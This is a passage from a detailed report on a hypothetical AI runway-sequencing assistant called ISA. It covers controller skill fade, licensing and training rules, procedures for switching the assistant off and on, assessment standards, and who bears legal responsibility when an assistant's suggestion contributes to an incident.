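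In the best-known medical case, a 2025 study of colonoscopy, doctors working without AI found fewer precancerous growths after their hospitals introduced it than before. The study did not assign doctors to use AI at random, so differences between patients or in workload could explain part of the decline. Spotting a growth on a screen is also a different task from ordering aircraft, and is more like noticing that BAW412 is too fast.

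The colonoscopy result is still relevant because the doctors kept doing most of the procedure. They guided the instrument and decided what to remove, while the AI helped them look. If their detection did get worse, doing a task every day does not preserve skill in the part that software helps with. In the same way, controllers who speak every clearance could lose the ability to predict landing times.

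### What ISA's controllers and the company's director said

The controllers in ISA's hazard review suggested using ISA only intermittently, to maintain their skills and avoid over-reliance, and said they would sometimes turn it off. The alternating group's result in the flight-planning experiment gives this idea some support.

A director of the air traffic company that helped develop ISA had the same concern. A human factors expert asked the director 40 questions in a half-day interview about accountability and responsibility, then separately asked what research was most urgently needed. The director answered that it was research on ways to prevent skill fade.

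The director was familiar with ISA and the controllers had found it useful, so general hostility to AI probably doesn't explain their concern. But their concern is a prediction, since the company doesn't yet use AI-based systems in its operations.

The director also said that the company would suspend the AI after an incident while it checked the system, and that service would resume quickly but probably at lower capacity. A breakdown may last only minutes, but a suspension could last for days and affect every shift, so that even the least practised controllers would have to work unaided.

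### Why the loss may be small

There is a good case that an assistant like ISA would do little damage to controllers' sequencing skill. At Level 2A, the controller still clears every aircraft by voice, watches it land or take off, and sees how large the gap was. The National Research Council panel recommended that controllers carry out a computer's preferred decision manually or by voice, because this encourages them to review it. The panel also warned that automation could degrade manual skills, but it was referring to the continued use of automation for most functions, and ISA automates only part of one.

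This argument is convincing for clearances and fairly convincing for gaps. It is weaker for prediction and for revising a plan, because a controller can give a correct clearance without having worked out why that aircraft should go next. A supervisor listening to the radio could not tell whether the controller had worked it out.

Another argument is that controllers will need different skills. CANSO, the association of air navigation service providers, quotes an industry speaker, Villegas, who expects many routine tasks to disappear and controllers to need more flexibility and resilience, and a thorough understanding of how the AI makes decisions. That may be right while the AI is working, but IFATCA's policy is that controllers should always be able to manage their traffic safely if it fails. They would then need to estimate for themselves when a flight such as BAW412 will land, and flexibility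 may not help much if they have lost that skill.

A tower could also make the fallback easier. The National Research Council panel recommended designing systems so that recovery does not depend on skills that are likely to degrade. Without ISA, for example, controllers might keep the arrivals in order and release departures only into gaps well above the minimum. This would require less skill but use the runway less efficiently.

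Even a small loss of efficiency could leave a supervisor much less time to act. Suppose the controllers at the invented tower, who handle 32 movements an hour unaided, become less sure of the gaps and need ten extra seconds for each movement. Their manual rate falls to 29.4 movements an hour. With 38 scheduled, six aircraft are waiting after 42 minutes instead of an hour. Traffic takes 40 minutes to fall after the supervisor asks for a reduction, so the supervisor has to ask within about two minutes of the failure instead of 20.

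Experienced controllers who use ISA mainly as a warning system would probably lose little of their sequencing skill. The risk is greater for trainees who learn with its suggestions always on, and for towers that use it to schedule more flights.

### How to find out

Determining whether controllers have lost the skill requires comparing how well they sequence traffic unaided before they start using the assistant and after a year or more with it. Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues (2024) provide a model for part of this comparison. They used simulated air traffic control to study "return-to-manual" performance, which is how accurately and quickly people detect conflicts when automation fails.

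However, a sudden failure tests both the controller's skill and their picture of the traffic. *Operator selection for human-automation teaming* (Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues, 2024) measured manual skill with a separate task, in which participants judged whether pairs of aircraft were in conflict, and examined whether this skill predicted how well they responded to failures. A tower study could similarly include one exercise without ISA from the start and another in which ISA fails halfway through. If controllers did worse than before only in the second, the likely cause would be a poor picture of the traffic, not skill fade.

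Each part of the skill also needs its own measure. A single score might hide a decline in one part, because fluent clearances could make up for poor predictions in easy traffic. Researchers could pause the simulator, ask controllers when a flight such as BAW412 will land, and compare the answer with the actual landing time. They could also record the gaps controllers accept, how long they take to find a new order after a go-around, and how many aircraft use the runway.

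The study would need more people than ISA's trial had. Suppose each controller's change in hourly movements varies with a standard deviation $s$ of 3, and the researchers want an 80% chance of detecting an average fall of $d$ at the usual 5% significance level. The approximate number of controllers is

$$n = 7.84\left(\frac{s}{d}\right)^2$$

A study would need about 11 controllers to detect the fall from 32 to 29.4 movements. A comparison group without ISA would help rule out other causes, such as a change in traffic or familiarity with the test, but the study would then need about 21 controllers in each group. That is probably more than one tower can spare, so several towers would have to take part.

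Researchers can test these skills before ISA enters service. Approach controllers have worked with arrival managers for years, and researchers could use a simulator to measure how well they space and order traffic without those tools. For newcomers, the fairest test would be to train one group with suggestions and another without, then give both the same unaided exercise before they qualify. If the two groups predicted landing times equally well, there would be much less reason to fear that newcomers never acquire the skill.

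## Training and procedures for working without the assistant

European rules require controllers to train for abnormal situations and to work a minimum number of hours, but they do not require any of those hours to be worked without an assistant. A tower could therefore meet every training rule while its controllers lost practice at sequencing traffic alone. It could add this practice to its own training plans without waiting for new law. Deciding how much to schedule is harder, because nobody has measured how much is enough.

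### What the licensing rules already require

Regulation (EU) 2015/340 governs controllers' licences in the European Union. A student first completes initial training, then trains at a particular tower for a unit endorsement, the entry on the licence that allows the holder to work there. The employer then keeps its controllers up to standard through a unit competence scheme, which the responsible authority must approve.

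The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/2143* (2025) reorganises this training around what controllers can be observed doing. Its wording on minimum hours has applied since 13 May 2026, and most of the rest applies from 1 January 2029. The last column of the table is a proposal, not part of the rules.

| Stage | What the amended rules require | Where an assistant would fit |
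|---|---|---|
| Initial training | A simulator assessment that includes the ability to "detect and respond to abnormal or emergency situations" | Learning to sequence without suggestions |
| Unit training | At least one assessment in the tower "under normal operational conditions" | A second assessment with the assistant off |
| Conversion training | A course on a change, if the safety assessment shows a need for one | A course before the assistant enters service |
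| Refresher training | Standard procedures, human factors, and "abnormal and emergency situations", with an exam or assessment | Wrong suggestions and sudden failures |
| Unit competence scheme | No more than 90 days away from the position, and a minimum number of hours | A minimum number of hours without the assistant |

If ISA is normally on in the tower, the "normal operational conditions" for the assessment include it, and a trainee could qualify without an assessor ever seeing them sequence traffic without it. The rules allow simulator sessions for procedures that did not come up in live traffic, but do not require them. A tower with an assistant should include an unaided session in every assessment.

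Minimum hours have a similar weakness, because an hour with ISA on counts as much as an hour with it off. Instructors may count teaching time for up to half of their required hours, so the people who teach unaided sequencing might do the least of it themselves. Employers must already record each controller's hours and could easily note whether ISA was on. The rules set only the minimum contents of a competence scheme, so a tower may add its own minimum for unaided hours.

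The regulation's definition of an abnormal situation covers degraded situations that controllers rarely meet and for which they have no automatic skills. Losing ISA could fit that definition for a controller who has used it for five years, but in its first week experienced controllers would only return to the job they did the week before. Refresher courses should therefore cover working without ISA before any controller finds this abnormal. *ATCO Refresher Training* describes the main purpose of these courses as reinforcing knowledge and skills and preventing their erosion, so they should include ordinary unaided sequencing as well as emergencies.

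In June 2026, EASA issued non-binding material to support the new rules. *ED Decision 2026/004/R* (2026) aims to ensure that new controllers can handle complex and dense traffic, and to allow more virtual training. Neither aim is specific to AI, so a tower that introduced an AI assistant would probably have to write its own standard for working without it.

In the United States, the FAA trains its controllers under an internal order, JO 3120.4, which similarly distinguishes supplemental training, which covers new equipment and procedures, from refresher training, which maintains what controllers already know. Because the FAA employs these controllers, it could require hours working without the assistant by changing its own orders.

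### What controllers would have to learn

*Human Factors Requirements for Human-AI Teaming in Aviation* reports nine requirements for new competencies and nine for training, but the example requirements it publishes are from other areas. Controllers in the ISA simulations said they would want specialised training.

Stroeve and colleagues recommend that staff see examples of AI errors during training, and that controllers learn what ISA does and does not take into account and when its advice is less reliable. They also recommend refresher training and periodic work without ISA. ISA's design and management teams accepted the recommendations on reliability and on working without ISA.

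Trainees should learn to sequence traffic before they see ISA's suggestions, because someone who starts with ISA on may learn to check a sequence without learning to produce one. They could reach the tower's standard unaided and then take the same conversion course as their experienced colleagues. This would lengthen their training, and if the tower scheduled more flights than a person can handle alone, trainees could practise the busiest hours unaided only in a simulator.

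The conversion course could start with what ISA can't take into account. ISA doesn't receive radio calls, so if the KLM321 crew report a door problem, its sequence still includes their takeoff. An instructor could freeze the simulator at ten moments and ask which of ISA's landing times the controller would doubt, and why. These moments should include conditions ISA may not handle well, such as unusual winds, military aircraft and fuel emergencies.

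Controllers need to see correct warnings as well as false alarms to learn to tell them apart. If an exercise contains 20 suggestions, four of them wrong, a controller who rejects all four but also eight of the 16 good ones has mostly learned to distrust ISA. The instructor should count both the wrong suggestions accepted and the good ones rejected, and go through the evidence the controller could have used, such as a normal approach speed on the radar display. Some exercises should contain no errors, so that controllers don't come to expect one.

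Controllers also have to learn when it is too late to reject a suggestion. In the earlier example, with KLM321 waiting beside the runway, a controller needed about 112 seconds to reject the change and get the aircraft safely away. The simulator could present the same wrong suggestion with 130 seconds left and again with 100. The controller should send KLM321 first when 130 seconds remain, but accept the suggestion and let BAW412 land when only 100 remain, because KLM321 can no longer leave in time.

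A sudden failure of the assistant at peak traffic is best practised as a team, because taking over includes calling the approach controllers and the supervisor, and a controller who rehearses alone does not learn how long those calls take. Once controllers have practised assistant failures and go-arounds separately, a failure during a go-around would make a demanding final exercise.

To practise handovers, the instructor could leave one outdated ISA change on the strips and see whether the incoming controller finds it. The outgoing controller should have to explain which parts of the order are their own. If nobody catches the outdated change, the briefing may be as much at fault as either controller.

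Controllers also need to practice regaining trust in ISA after a failure, because they may reject everything it suggests or immediately go back to accepting everything. The instructor could restore ISA halfway through an exercise and show its predicted landing times next to the actual ones, giving the controller some evidence for deciding how far to rely on it. Controllers have more reason to trust ISA if engineers have found and fixed the cause of the failure than if a restart happened to work.

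Training can't make up for every weakness in the software, though. *Human Factors Requirements for Human-AI Teaming in Aviation* says that training people to operate a poorly designed system is a poor strategy. It would be better to build an uncertainty display into ISA than to teach controllers to guess whether it is uncertain.

### Ways to keep the skill current

Controllers in the ISA trials said they would probably use ISA when their workload was high. They would stay in practice at working without it in light traffic, but would rely on it in the heaviest traffic, where losing it would be hardest to manage. Any plan for maintaining the ability to work without ISA therefore has to include practice in busy traffic.

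The most realistic method is to schedule hours of live traffic with the suggestions off. Busier hours give more practice in judging gaps. At 20 movements an hour, the controller has an average of three minutes between runway movements, and few gaps are difficult to judge. At 32 an hour, the average is less than two minutes.

Practising without the assistant at busy times reduces capacity if the airport has scheduled more flights than controllers can handle unaided. The invented tower handles 38 movements an hour with the assistant and 32 without it. If it had 20 controllers and each worked one peak hour a month unaided, it would give up six movements in each of 240 hours a year, or 1,440 in all. That is about a sixth of the 8,760 it would lose by capping every peak hour at 32.

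Live practice also means that mistakes affect real aircraft. If a controller worked unaided last week, the risk should be close to that of towers today. A controller who has not worked unaided for a year should start in the simulator, then work moderate traffic with a colleague alongside ready to help, because an unaided peak hour would test their skills on live traffic. The supervisor should announce each unaided period in advance and end it if the weather worsens or the controller asks.

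Simulator sessions avoid this risk and let controllers practise rare events, such as a failure during a go-around. A two-hour session every three months would take 160 controller-hours a year at the invented tower. Adding an instructor and someone to play the pilots brings the total to 480 staff-hours, or about 0.3 of a full-time post at 1,600 hours a year. Staff availability may be a bigger obstacle than cost. The European Commission gives the limited availability of controllers as a reason for changing the licensing rules, and a short-staffed tower is likely to cancel practice before it cancels flights.

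Virtual training could save some travel, since instructors and students do not have to be in the same place. It is better suited to lessons on ISA's inputs and discussions of recorded errors than to practising for a sudden failure, which requires a realistic view, radio and strips.

Surprise failures of the assistant belong in the simulator, for the same reason that deliberately wrong suggestions do. If every session included a failure, controllers would soon expect it. If an instructor included one at random in a third of the sessions, about a fifth of controllers would go through four sessions without any. A better plan would guarantee each controller one failure a year without revealing which session will include it.

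The cheapest method may be for ISA to sometimes hold back its suggestion until the controller has entered an order or a landing time, then show both. Controllers would practise prediction, the part of the skill most at risk, and get immediate feedback. If the tower is open 16 hours a day, each of its 20 controllers spends about 290 hours a year at the runway position. Asking for an estimate three times an hour would give each of them almost 900 practice estimates a year. Eight hours in the simulator, at 32 movements an hour, would cover only about 250 movements.

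ISA has no such function, and adding one could be dangerous if it delayed a warning. ISA's designers could limit the function to aircraft at least 8 miles out, which at 140 knots are almost three and a half minutes from the runway, and cancel the question if the gap needed urgent attention. Controllers might also start entering any answer just to see ISA's. Comparing their estimates with the actual landing times would show fairly quickly whether they were doing this.

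| Method | What it practises best | Main cost | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live hours without ISA | The whole job, in real traffic | Fewer movements at peak times | Mistakes affect real aircraft |
| Simulator sessions | Rare and difficult situations | Controllers, instructors and simulator time | Traffic may behave too predictably |
| Surprise failures in the simulator | Noticing a failure and recovering | Planning to keep them unexpected | Controllers prepare for the exercise |
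| Own order first | Predicting landing times | A few seconds for each question | A delayed warning, or careless answers |

These methods work better together because none of them covers the whole skill. IFATCA considers simulator training and manual exercises essential for preventing a loss of proficiency, but does not say how often controllers need them. Neither the flight-planning experiment described earlier nor the 90-day limit in the licensing rules establishes how often. The limit applies to controllers who have not worked at the position at all, whereas an ISA user would be working there every week.

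A tower also needs a rule for missed practice. If a controller misses two sessions in a row, the supervisor could require a second controller to be available whenever that controller works peak hours, until they catch up. Without such a rule, controllers would miss most of their scheduled unaided practice during a staff shortage, when the tower would have the fewest people to help if the assistant failed.

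### Switching the assistant off and bringing it back

Stroeve and colleagues write that ISA's concept of operations and manual define the changes in procedure, but their article does not reproduce them. The arrangements here are proposals based on ISA's known weaknesses.

The controller at the runway position should be able to switch the suggestions off at any time, with one action and without asking, because asking takes time and the controller has to act on the next suggestion. Controllers who switch ISA off know which order they intend to follow, but switching it back on may give them several changes to deal with at once, so that should need the supervisor's agreement as well. An off switch is not enough on its own, because IFATCA also wants controllers to be able to recognise equipment that has failed or is working badly.

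| Situation | Who turns the suggestions off | When they may return |
|---|---|---|
| The controller doubts the suggestions | The controller | When the controller and supervisor agree |
| Position data is missing or too old | The software, with an alert | After a check of new landing times |
| The runway direction changes | The controller, before the change | After the first few landings in the new direction |
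| An emergency, a hijacking or unusual military traffic | The controller | When the affected aircraft is no longer in the sequence |
| An incident, or a software update | The employer | After a technical check and a briefing |
| Planned practice | The supervisor | At the end of the period, or when the controller asks |

The runway change is on the list because ISA could apply the landing-time model for the wrong direction to aircraft already approaching if someone changed the runway setting late. Emergencies could come off the list once the designers had tested ISA in those conditions.

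If ISA's suggestions are off because its landing times are wrong, its warnings are unreliable too and should also be off. During planned practice, ISA's suggestions about the order could be off while it still warns the controller when a gap looks dangerously short. The instructor would record each warning, because a controller who received three warnings in an hour did not really work that hour unaided.

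The display should show whether ISA is on, off or being checked, where the controller can see it without opening a menu. At a handover, the outgoing controller would give ISA's state, the reason for it and where the current landing order came from. For example, the controller might say, "ISA has been off since 14:10 because its landing times were late in the strong wind. The strips are in my order." The incoming controller would repeat this before taking over.

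Before the suggestions return, ISA could calculate landing times in the background without changing the strips, and someone could compare the next ten with the actual landing times. At 20 movements an hour, half of them arrivals, this takes about an hour. If all ten were close, the tower could rule out a large, constant error but not an occasional one, because up to 26% of predictions could still be bad (95% confidence limit). This is another reason to bring ISA back only in quiet traffic.

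### Setting a pass standard

A tower needs to decide what counts as being able to work without ISA. Under the amended European rules, a performance criterion has three parts: something an assessor can observe, the conditions in which it happens, and the level that is good enough. Working without ISA can be one of the conditions. For example, with ISA off, traffic at 32 movements an hour and one go-around, a tower might require a controller to release departures only into gaps that would still be safe if the crew started ten seconds late. The tower would also have to specify how many minor lapses it would accept.

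NATS, which trains British controllers, and its research partners have shown how such an assessment might work, although they tested software. In *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control*, Carvell, Thomas and colleagues (2026) adapted the exam from the first simulator course for trainees who will control traffic between airports. British regulations set the requirements for that course. The researchers ran two AI agents, Hawk and Falcon, through three 30-minute exercises that the developers had not seen.

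An instructor watched each run and graded the agent on safety, controlling, planning and coordination with neighbouring sectors. The four grades ranged from "not achieved" to "fully achieved", and the instructor had to give written reasons. A certified assessor then read all the reports and decided whether each competency was satisfactory, and a candidate had to be satisfactory in all of them. No fixed score guaranteed a pass, because one small slip matters less than the same mistake in every run. The human course also grades communication and human factors, which the researchers left out for the agents.

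In January 2025, Hawk, which follows rules drawn from interviews with experts, was unsatisfactory in all four areas. Falcon, which searches for efficient routes mathematically, passed only coordination. In August, after changes based on the instructors' comments, Hawk passed everything except safety.

The safety grades are the most useful part for a control tower. The agents kept the aircraft far enough apart, but they did not always ensure that the aircraft would stay that way. Trainees learn to give instructions that would keep aircraft apart even if the controller gave no more. By that standard, a controller who sends KLM321 into a gap with two seconds to spare has done badly, even if both aircraft are unharmed.

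Judging the method as well as the outcome also makes a short test more informative. If a controller completes three exercises without a serious problem, the chance of one in the next exercise could still be as high as 63%, using a 95% confidence limit. Three half-hour exercises at 32 movements an hour contain 48 movements. If an assessor examined every movement and found no unsafe gap, the same confidence limit for the chance of an unsafe gap at each movement would be about 6%, assuming the decisions are independent.

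Assessors do not always agree, however. Carvell and colleagues had at least seven instructors grade each of 19 recorded runs, some by trainees and some by agents. The average correlation between their grades was 0.59, where 1 would mean that they ranked the runs identically. This is far better than chance, and they agreed about as well on people as on software. But it is too low to let one assessor decide a borderline case. If the assessors' errors are independent, the reliability of the average of $k$ assessors is roughly

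$$R_k = \frac{k r}{1 + (k-1) r}$$

where $r$ is the correlation between two of them. With $r = 0.59$, two assessors reach 0.74 and three reach 0.81. A tower could have one assessor watch the exercise and another grade the recording, and bring in a third if they disagreed.

The simulator also has to be accurate. When the researchers replayed trainees' exercises in their own simulator, aircraft were on average 0.17 to 0.26 nautical miles from where the college's simulator had put them. That hardly matters between airports, where aircraft must be 5 miles apart horizontally or 1,000 feet vertically. But at 140 knots, an error that size amounts to four to seven seconds of flight, a large part of the 13 seconds the controller had in the earliest KLM example. A runway test would need a more accurate simulator, and its own exercises with visual checks and runway crossings.

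Some errors, such as clearing two aircraft onto the runway in conflict, should mean an immediate fail whatever the other grades. Speed is harder to grade, because a controller who needs a minute to recover from a failure but holds every departure during that time has acted safely. The assessor should pass that controller on safety and record the lower traffic rate, which the tower needs to plan its manual capacity.

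Assessors need suitable experience too. The European rules require those who assess unit endorsements to have worked at the position for at least a year, but they could have spent that whole year with ISA on. A tower should ask its assessors to pass the unaided test themselves. EASA's *Easy Access Rules for Air Traffic Controllers’ Licensing and Certification* (2024) also bars assessors from assessing anyone if their objectivity could be affected. A supervisor who helped develop the assistant should probably leave the unaided test to someone else.

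A controller who failed the test could not safely keep working alone with ISA, since ISA might stop during any shift. They could work alongside a colleague while they retrained, then take the test again. The amended rules require employers to have an appeal process and to treat controllers fairly if their endorsements can't be extended. Fair treatment also matters for safety, because controllers would have a reason to hide that they were out of practice if a failed test threatened their jobs.

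### A sample year at one tower

The following programme is an illustration, not a recommendation from any regulator. It assumes that ISA is finished and has passed its safety assessment, and it uses the invented tower with 20 controllers. The airport schedules no more than 32 movements an hour at any time of year, so controllers can handle every scheduled flight without ISA.

| Period | What happens | Time off the roster, per controller |
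|---|---|---|
| Months 1–2 | A first test without ISA: three 30-minute simulator exercises and a debriefing | 2 hours |
| Month 3 | Conversion course, half of it in the simulator, with wrong suggestions and a sudden failure | 12 hours |
| Months 4–6 | ISA on outside peak hours, with one live hour without it every two weeks | None |
| Months 6 and 9 | A simulator session in each month, with a surprise failure in one of them | 4 hours |
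| Months 7–12 | ISA on at peak hours too, with the unaided hours moving to busier times | None |
| Month 12 | The first test again, with new exercises | 2 hours |

The 20 hours per controller come to 400 for the whole tower. Instructors and people playing the pilots add 560 hours, and a second assessor for the two tests adds 60. The total of 1,020 hours is a little under two-thirds of a full-time post. The live hours without ISA would take up about 9% of the tower's opening hours from month 4.

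ISA starts outside the peaks so that controllers can learn how it behaves while they have time to check it. The year also fits the advice in *Human Factors Requirements for Human-AI Teaming in Aviation* that the first six to 12 months of operation are a particularly important time to monitor a new AI system. The tower would log wrong landing times, rejected suggestions and every switch-off, and use them in the later simulator sessions.

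If the average manual rate fell between the two tests, the airport should not add flights until the rate recovers. With 20 controllers and the same assumptions as in the earlier calculation, the tests could detect an average fall of about 1.9 movements an hour but could miss a smaller one. A serious decline in one or two controllers might not show in the average, so the tower should also look at each controller's results.

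Evidence and existing rules support the programme's main elements better than its numbers. The licensing rules provide for conversion and refresher training, and ISA's reviewers asked that controllers be exposed to errors and regularly work without ISA. But no study shows that one unaided hour a fortnight is enough, that two simulator sessions are better than one, or that 12 hours is the right length for the course. The number of wrong suggestions, the three-month wait before ISA is used at peaks and the yearly frequency of the test are also guesses.

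The tower could compare two practice schedules by giving half of its controllers an hour of work without the assistant every two weeks and the other half an hour every month. With ten people in each group, it could reliably detect only a difference of about 3.8 movements an hour or more, which is larger than any effect it is likely to see in a year. If ten such towers ran the same comparison, they could detect a difference as small as about 1.2 movements an hour.

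## Who is responsible when a suggestion leads to an incident

Even a well-trained controller may follow a wrong suggestion from ISA or reject a good one. If two aircraft then come too close on the runway, the employer, safety investigators and perhaps a prosecutor will want to know who was at fault. IFATCA asks whether the fault would lie with the controller who relied on the AI, its developer or the organisation that introduced it, but does not give an answer.

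Stroeve and colleagues consider who would be responsible in four possible accident scenarios. They call their analysis speculative because nobody yet knows how courts will treat AI in aviation operations.

### Four possible accidents

The first column of the table lists their cases. The other columns apply them to a tower with an assistant like ISA.

| What happened | What the controller knew | What the controller could do | What training should have covered |
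|---|---|---|---|
| The AI made an error that the controller could not override | Perhaps nothing until an aircraft moved | Nothing in time | Training would not have helped |
| The controller made an error without using the AI | The traffic, from the radar and the window | Everything a controller can do today | Sequencing without the AI |
| The AI made a wrong suggestion and the controller followed it | The new order and the reason, but not how reliable the landing time was | Keep the departure waiting | Recognising wrong suggestions |
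| The AI made a safer suggestion and the controller ignored it | That the AI considered the gap too short | Let the arrival land first | When the AI is likely to have better information |

With ISA, the controller can almost always override an error, because no aircraft moves until the controller clears it. An assistant that sent clearances itself after a short veto period could make errors that the controller couldn't override. The people who designed, approved and installed that system would then be the obvious ones to hold responsible.

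Stroeve and colleagues expect the law to be fairly simple in that case, and also when the controller was not using the AI. They may be too optimistic about the second case. Suppose a company suspends ISA, and the next day a controller who has relied on it for three years misjudges a gap. The controller made the mistake, but the employer decided how much unaided practice the controller got.

Responsibility is harder to judge when the controller follows a wrong suggestion. Suppose a wrong landing time leads ISA to move KLM321 ahead of BAW412, the controller clears KLM321, and BAW412 has to go around. The controller had a safe alternative, because KLM321 could have waited. But ISA did not indicate that its landing time was unreliable, and a controller who held every departure in that position would gain nothing from the assistant. Stroeve and colleagues say the controller decided to trust the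 AI, which may be too strong. ISA's changes stay on the strips even if the controller doesn't respond to them, so the controller might have followed the new order without noticing the change.

A controller who ignores a suggestion can be right or wrong, depending on whether ISA's landing time is correct. But only wrong decisions are likely to lead to an investigation. An investigator who already knows the outcome may find it hard to judge the decision by what the controller could see at the time.

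A controller could therefore get into trouble either for following ISA or for ignoring it. Ignoring a recorded warning would probably look worse in court than following a mistaken recommendation. If controllers come to believe this, they will tend to follow ISA when in doubt, even when their own judgement is better.

### Whether final authority makes the controller liable

The argument for holding the controller liable is that ISA only advises. The controller knows this, holds a licence to make the decision and gives the clearance that sets the aircraft moving. Stroeve and colleagues accept that, on the surface, the controller could be liable both for following a wrong suggestion and for ignoring a safer one. The rule on TCAS fits this view, because it relieves controllers of responsibility for an aircraft only while they have no authority over it. Controllers who kept the authority without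 the responsibility would also have less reason to check ISA's suggestions.

Stroeve and colleagues reply that people naturally come to rely on a tool that is nearly always right, especially if the tower handles more traffic because of it. They consider it too simple to call this complacency, because the system encourages the behaviour. A clumsy display or a misleading explanation also affects a controller's judgement, as does training that never shows the AI making an error or that the employer doesn't repeat when the software changes.

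The reply is convincing on blame, but the controller still has some responsibility. Authority establishes whose decision it was, while negligence generally depends on whether the person took reasonable care. A controller who had 60 seconds, a normal workload and recent training in ISA's errors is much harder to defend than one who had ten seconds and had never seen ISA fail.

Stroeve and colleagues also cite a fairness test, under which it is unfair to blame a controller if another would probably have done the same. A tower could try this in a simulator by giving ten colleagues the same traffic and the same wrong suggestion. If eight of them followed it, the controller would have a fairly good defence, although the 95% confidence interval for the true share would be 44% to 97%. The colleagues would also need to be unaware of the incident, which is difficult in a small tower.

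When the whole tower shares a bad habit, the test moves the question of fault to the employer, who should have noticed it. This answers the objection that the test could excuse such a habit.

### The moral crumple zone

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) examines several high-profile accidents involving automated systems and the media coverage of them. The title refers to holding someone responsible for an action when they had little control over the automated system involved. EPIC, an organisation that promotes ethnography, explains that a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, whereas a moral crumple zone protects the technology at the expense of the nearest human operator. This can happen by accident or by design.

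The idea fits best when the assistant acts before the controller can stop it. When a controller follows a wrong suggestion, the idea fits only in some circumstances. If ISA did not show its uncertainty, the tower was handling more flights than a person could sequence alone, and the controller had never practised with wrong suggestions, then other people made most of the important decisions. But if the controller had time to check and the radar display plainly contradicted ISA, blaming the controller would be justified.

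It fits least well when a controller ignores a safer suggestion, because that controller used the authority the tower had promised. An exception would be a tower where ISA had given so many false alarms that controllers had reasonably stopped trusting its alarms.

Courts don't always blame the operator closest to the accident. After the Überlingen collision, a Swiss court convicted three managers at Skyguide, which provided the air traffic control, of negligent manslaughter. According to DW's *Air Traffic Execs Guilty* (2007), they received one-year suspended sentences, and the judge said they had not taken enough care when they left a single controller in charge. The managers had blamed the controllers, but the judge did not accept as an excuse that someone else might have prevented the disaster. The court acquitted four other defendants, whom The Irish Times' *Air traffic managers convicted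 over 2002 collision* describes as controllers.

That trial was about staffing and supervision, which a judge can assess without understanding software. It would be harder to show that a manager should have known a landing-time model was unreliable in a certain wind. The moral crumple zone is therefore more useful as a warning than as a prediction of what courts will do.

### Just culture and its limits

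The European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 376/2014* (2014) defines just culture in aviation as one that does not punish front-line staff for actions or decisions "commensurate with their experience and training", but does not tolerate gross negligence, wilful violations or destructive acts. The aim is to encourage reporting, because people who fear punishment report fewer mistakes and the organisation then learns less.

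Controllers must report significant incidents within 72 hours. In return, the regulation gives them several protections:

- Authorities and employers may not use information about an incident to attribute blame or liability.
- An employer may not penalise staff on the basis of what a colleague, or they themselves, reported.
- In disciplinary or administrative proceedings, nobody may use the contents of a report against the person who made it or the people it mentions.
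- States must not start proceedings over unintentional breaches that they know about only from a report.

The last three protections do not cover wilful misconduct, or a serious disregard of an obvious risk combined with a profound failure of professional responsibility. Following a plausible suggestion from ISA would hardly ever fall under either exception. Ignoring an explicit warning might come closer, particularly if the controller gave no reason.

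The biggest gap in this protection is in the courts. National criminal law overrides the ban on proceedings, and victims can still sue for damages. The ban also covers only breaches that the authorities learned about through reports, so it may not help a controller whose incident is already in the news. Countries may extend the protection of reports to civil and criminal trials, but they don't have to. A European Commission report on the regulation found difficulties in applying the just culture provisions.

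A controller in Switzerland was prosecuted over an incident in Zurich on 15 March 2011, when two aircraft began taking off on crossing runways after being cleared in quick succession. One crew aborted its takeoff. Nobody was hurt, and the controller reported the incident voluntarily, according to a Skyguide statement in ATC Network's *Appeal by air traffic controller approved by Federal Tribunal*. *Just Culture in Switzerland* (Hummel and Baumgartner, 2023), which the controller, Hummel, co-wrote, describes what followed.

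The prosecutor used the public accident investigation report to bring charges in 2014. A district court acquitted Hummel in 2016, a higher court convicted him of negligence in 2018, and the Federal Court cleared him in October 2019. He did not work in the tower again until a training shift in April 2021, ten years after losing his place there. Meanwhile, the airport and Skyguide made 21 changes. They moved most calibration flights, which had been under way during the incident, to night-time. They also planned a second controller position for busy periods and introduced earlier warnings of conflicting clearances. These changes suggest much of the risk came from how the organisations ran the airport.

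The Federal Court based the acquittal mainly on how much danger there had been, so it was not a victory for just culture. A few months earlier, the same court had upheld another controller's conviction over a 2013 incident between airports. VISCHER, a Swiss law firm, writes that this appeared to be the country's first binding criminal conviction of a controller. The court gave no weight to the argument that aircraft carry warning systems that can correct human error. A controller who cleared KLM321 too late might likewise get little help from arguing that ISA should have given a warning.

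Switzerland is not in the EU, and aviation associations responded by calling for the EU's rules to become part of Swiss law. That would probably help with reporting, but a similar trial would still be possible because the EU regulation also leaves national criminal law in place.

Kirwan's *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Future Aviation Safety Culture* (2024) proposes running simulated court cases before an accident happens. Lawyers could argue one case in which the controller followed ISA and another in which the controller ignored it, using the same display and training records. A mock judgment could reveal missing evidence while there was still time to change the software or the training, though it would not bind a real court.

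### Controllers, employers, developers and states

IFATCA regards every failure as human, including those usually called technical, because people build technology as well as use it. In its view, the task is to divide responsibility among those people. They face different kinds of liability, and more than one may be liable for the same accident.

The controller faces the greatest risk of criminal charges and of losing a licence or post. Victims seeking civil damages would more often pursue the employer, which is usually liable for its staff's negligence and has more money. The service provider may also be at fault, for example if it scheduled 38 movements an hour without checking that controllers could cope when ISA failed. Kirwan's article quotes the view that responsibility shifts towards the organisation if it has not trained its controllers well enough for AI.

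A developer could be liable for the software even if nobody at the company was careless. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) expressly treats software as a product. An injured passenger would have to prove the damage, the defect and the link between them. If technical complexity makes the defect or the link excessively difficult to prove, a court may presume it. The directive covers people's injuries and private property, so an airline could not use it to claim for a damaged aircraft.

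The directive also does not let a developer pay the victim less on the grounds that a third party contributed to the damage. If a defect in ISA and a controller's mistake together caused an injury, the developer could not avoid paying by pointing to the controller's final authority. The victim would still have to prove that ISA was defective, and a single wrong landing time may not be enough. An organisation that develops software for its own use also counts as a manufacturer, so an air traffic company that helped build an assistant might be liable in two roles.

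Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put the directive into national law. It applies only to products that reach the market or enter service after that date. Until then, the older rules apply. ISA has never been in service, and a finished version would come under the directive.

The state may be liable because it is responsible for air traffic services in its airspace, even if a company provides them. After the Überlingen collision, a court in Konstanz ruled in 2006 that Germany was liable to the Tupolev's airline because Germany had left control of the airspace there to Skyguide without a proper legal basis. Germany appealed, and the parties settled before a higher court decided the legal question. A state's aviation authority might also face questions about why it approved an assistant, depending on national law.

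### What ISA's partner company would do

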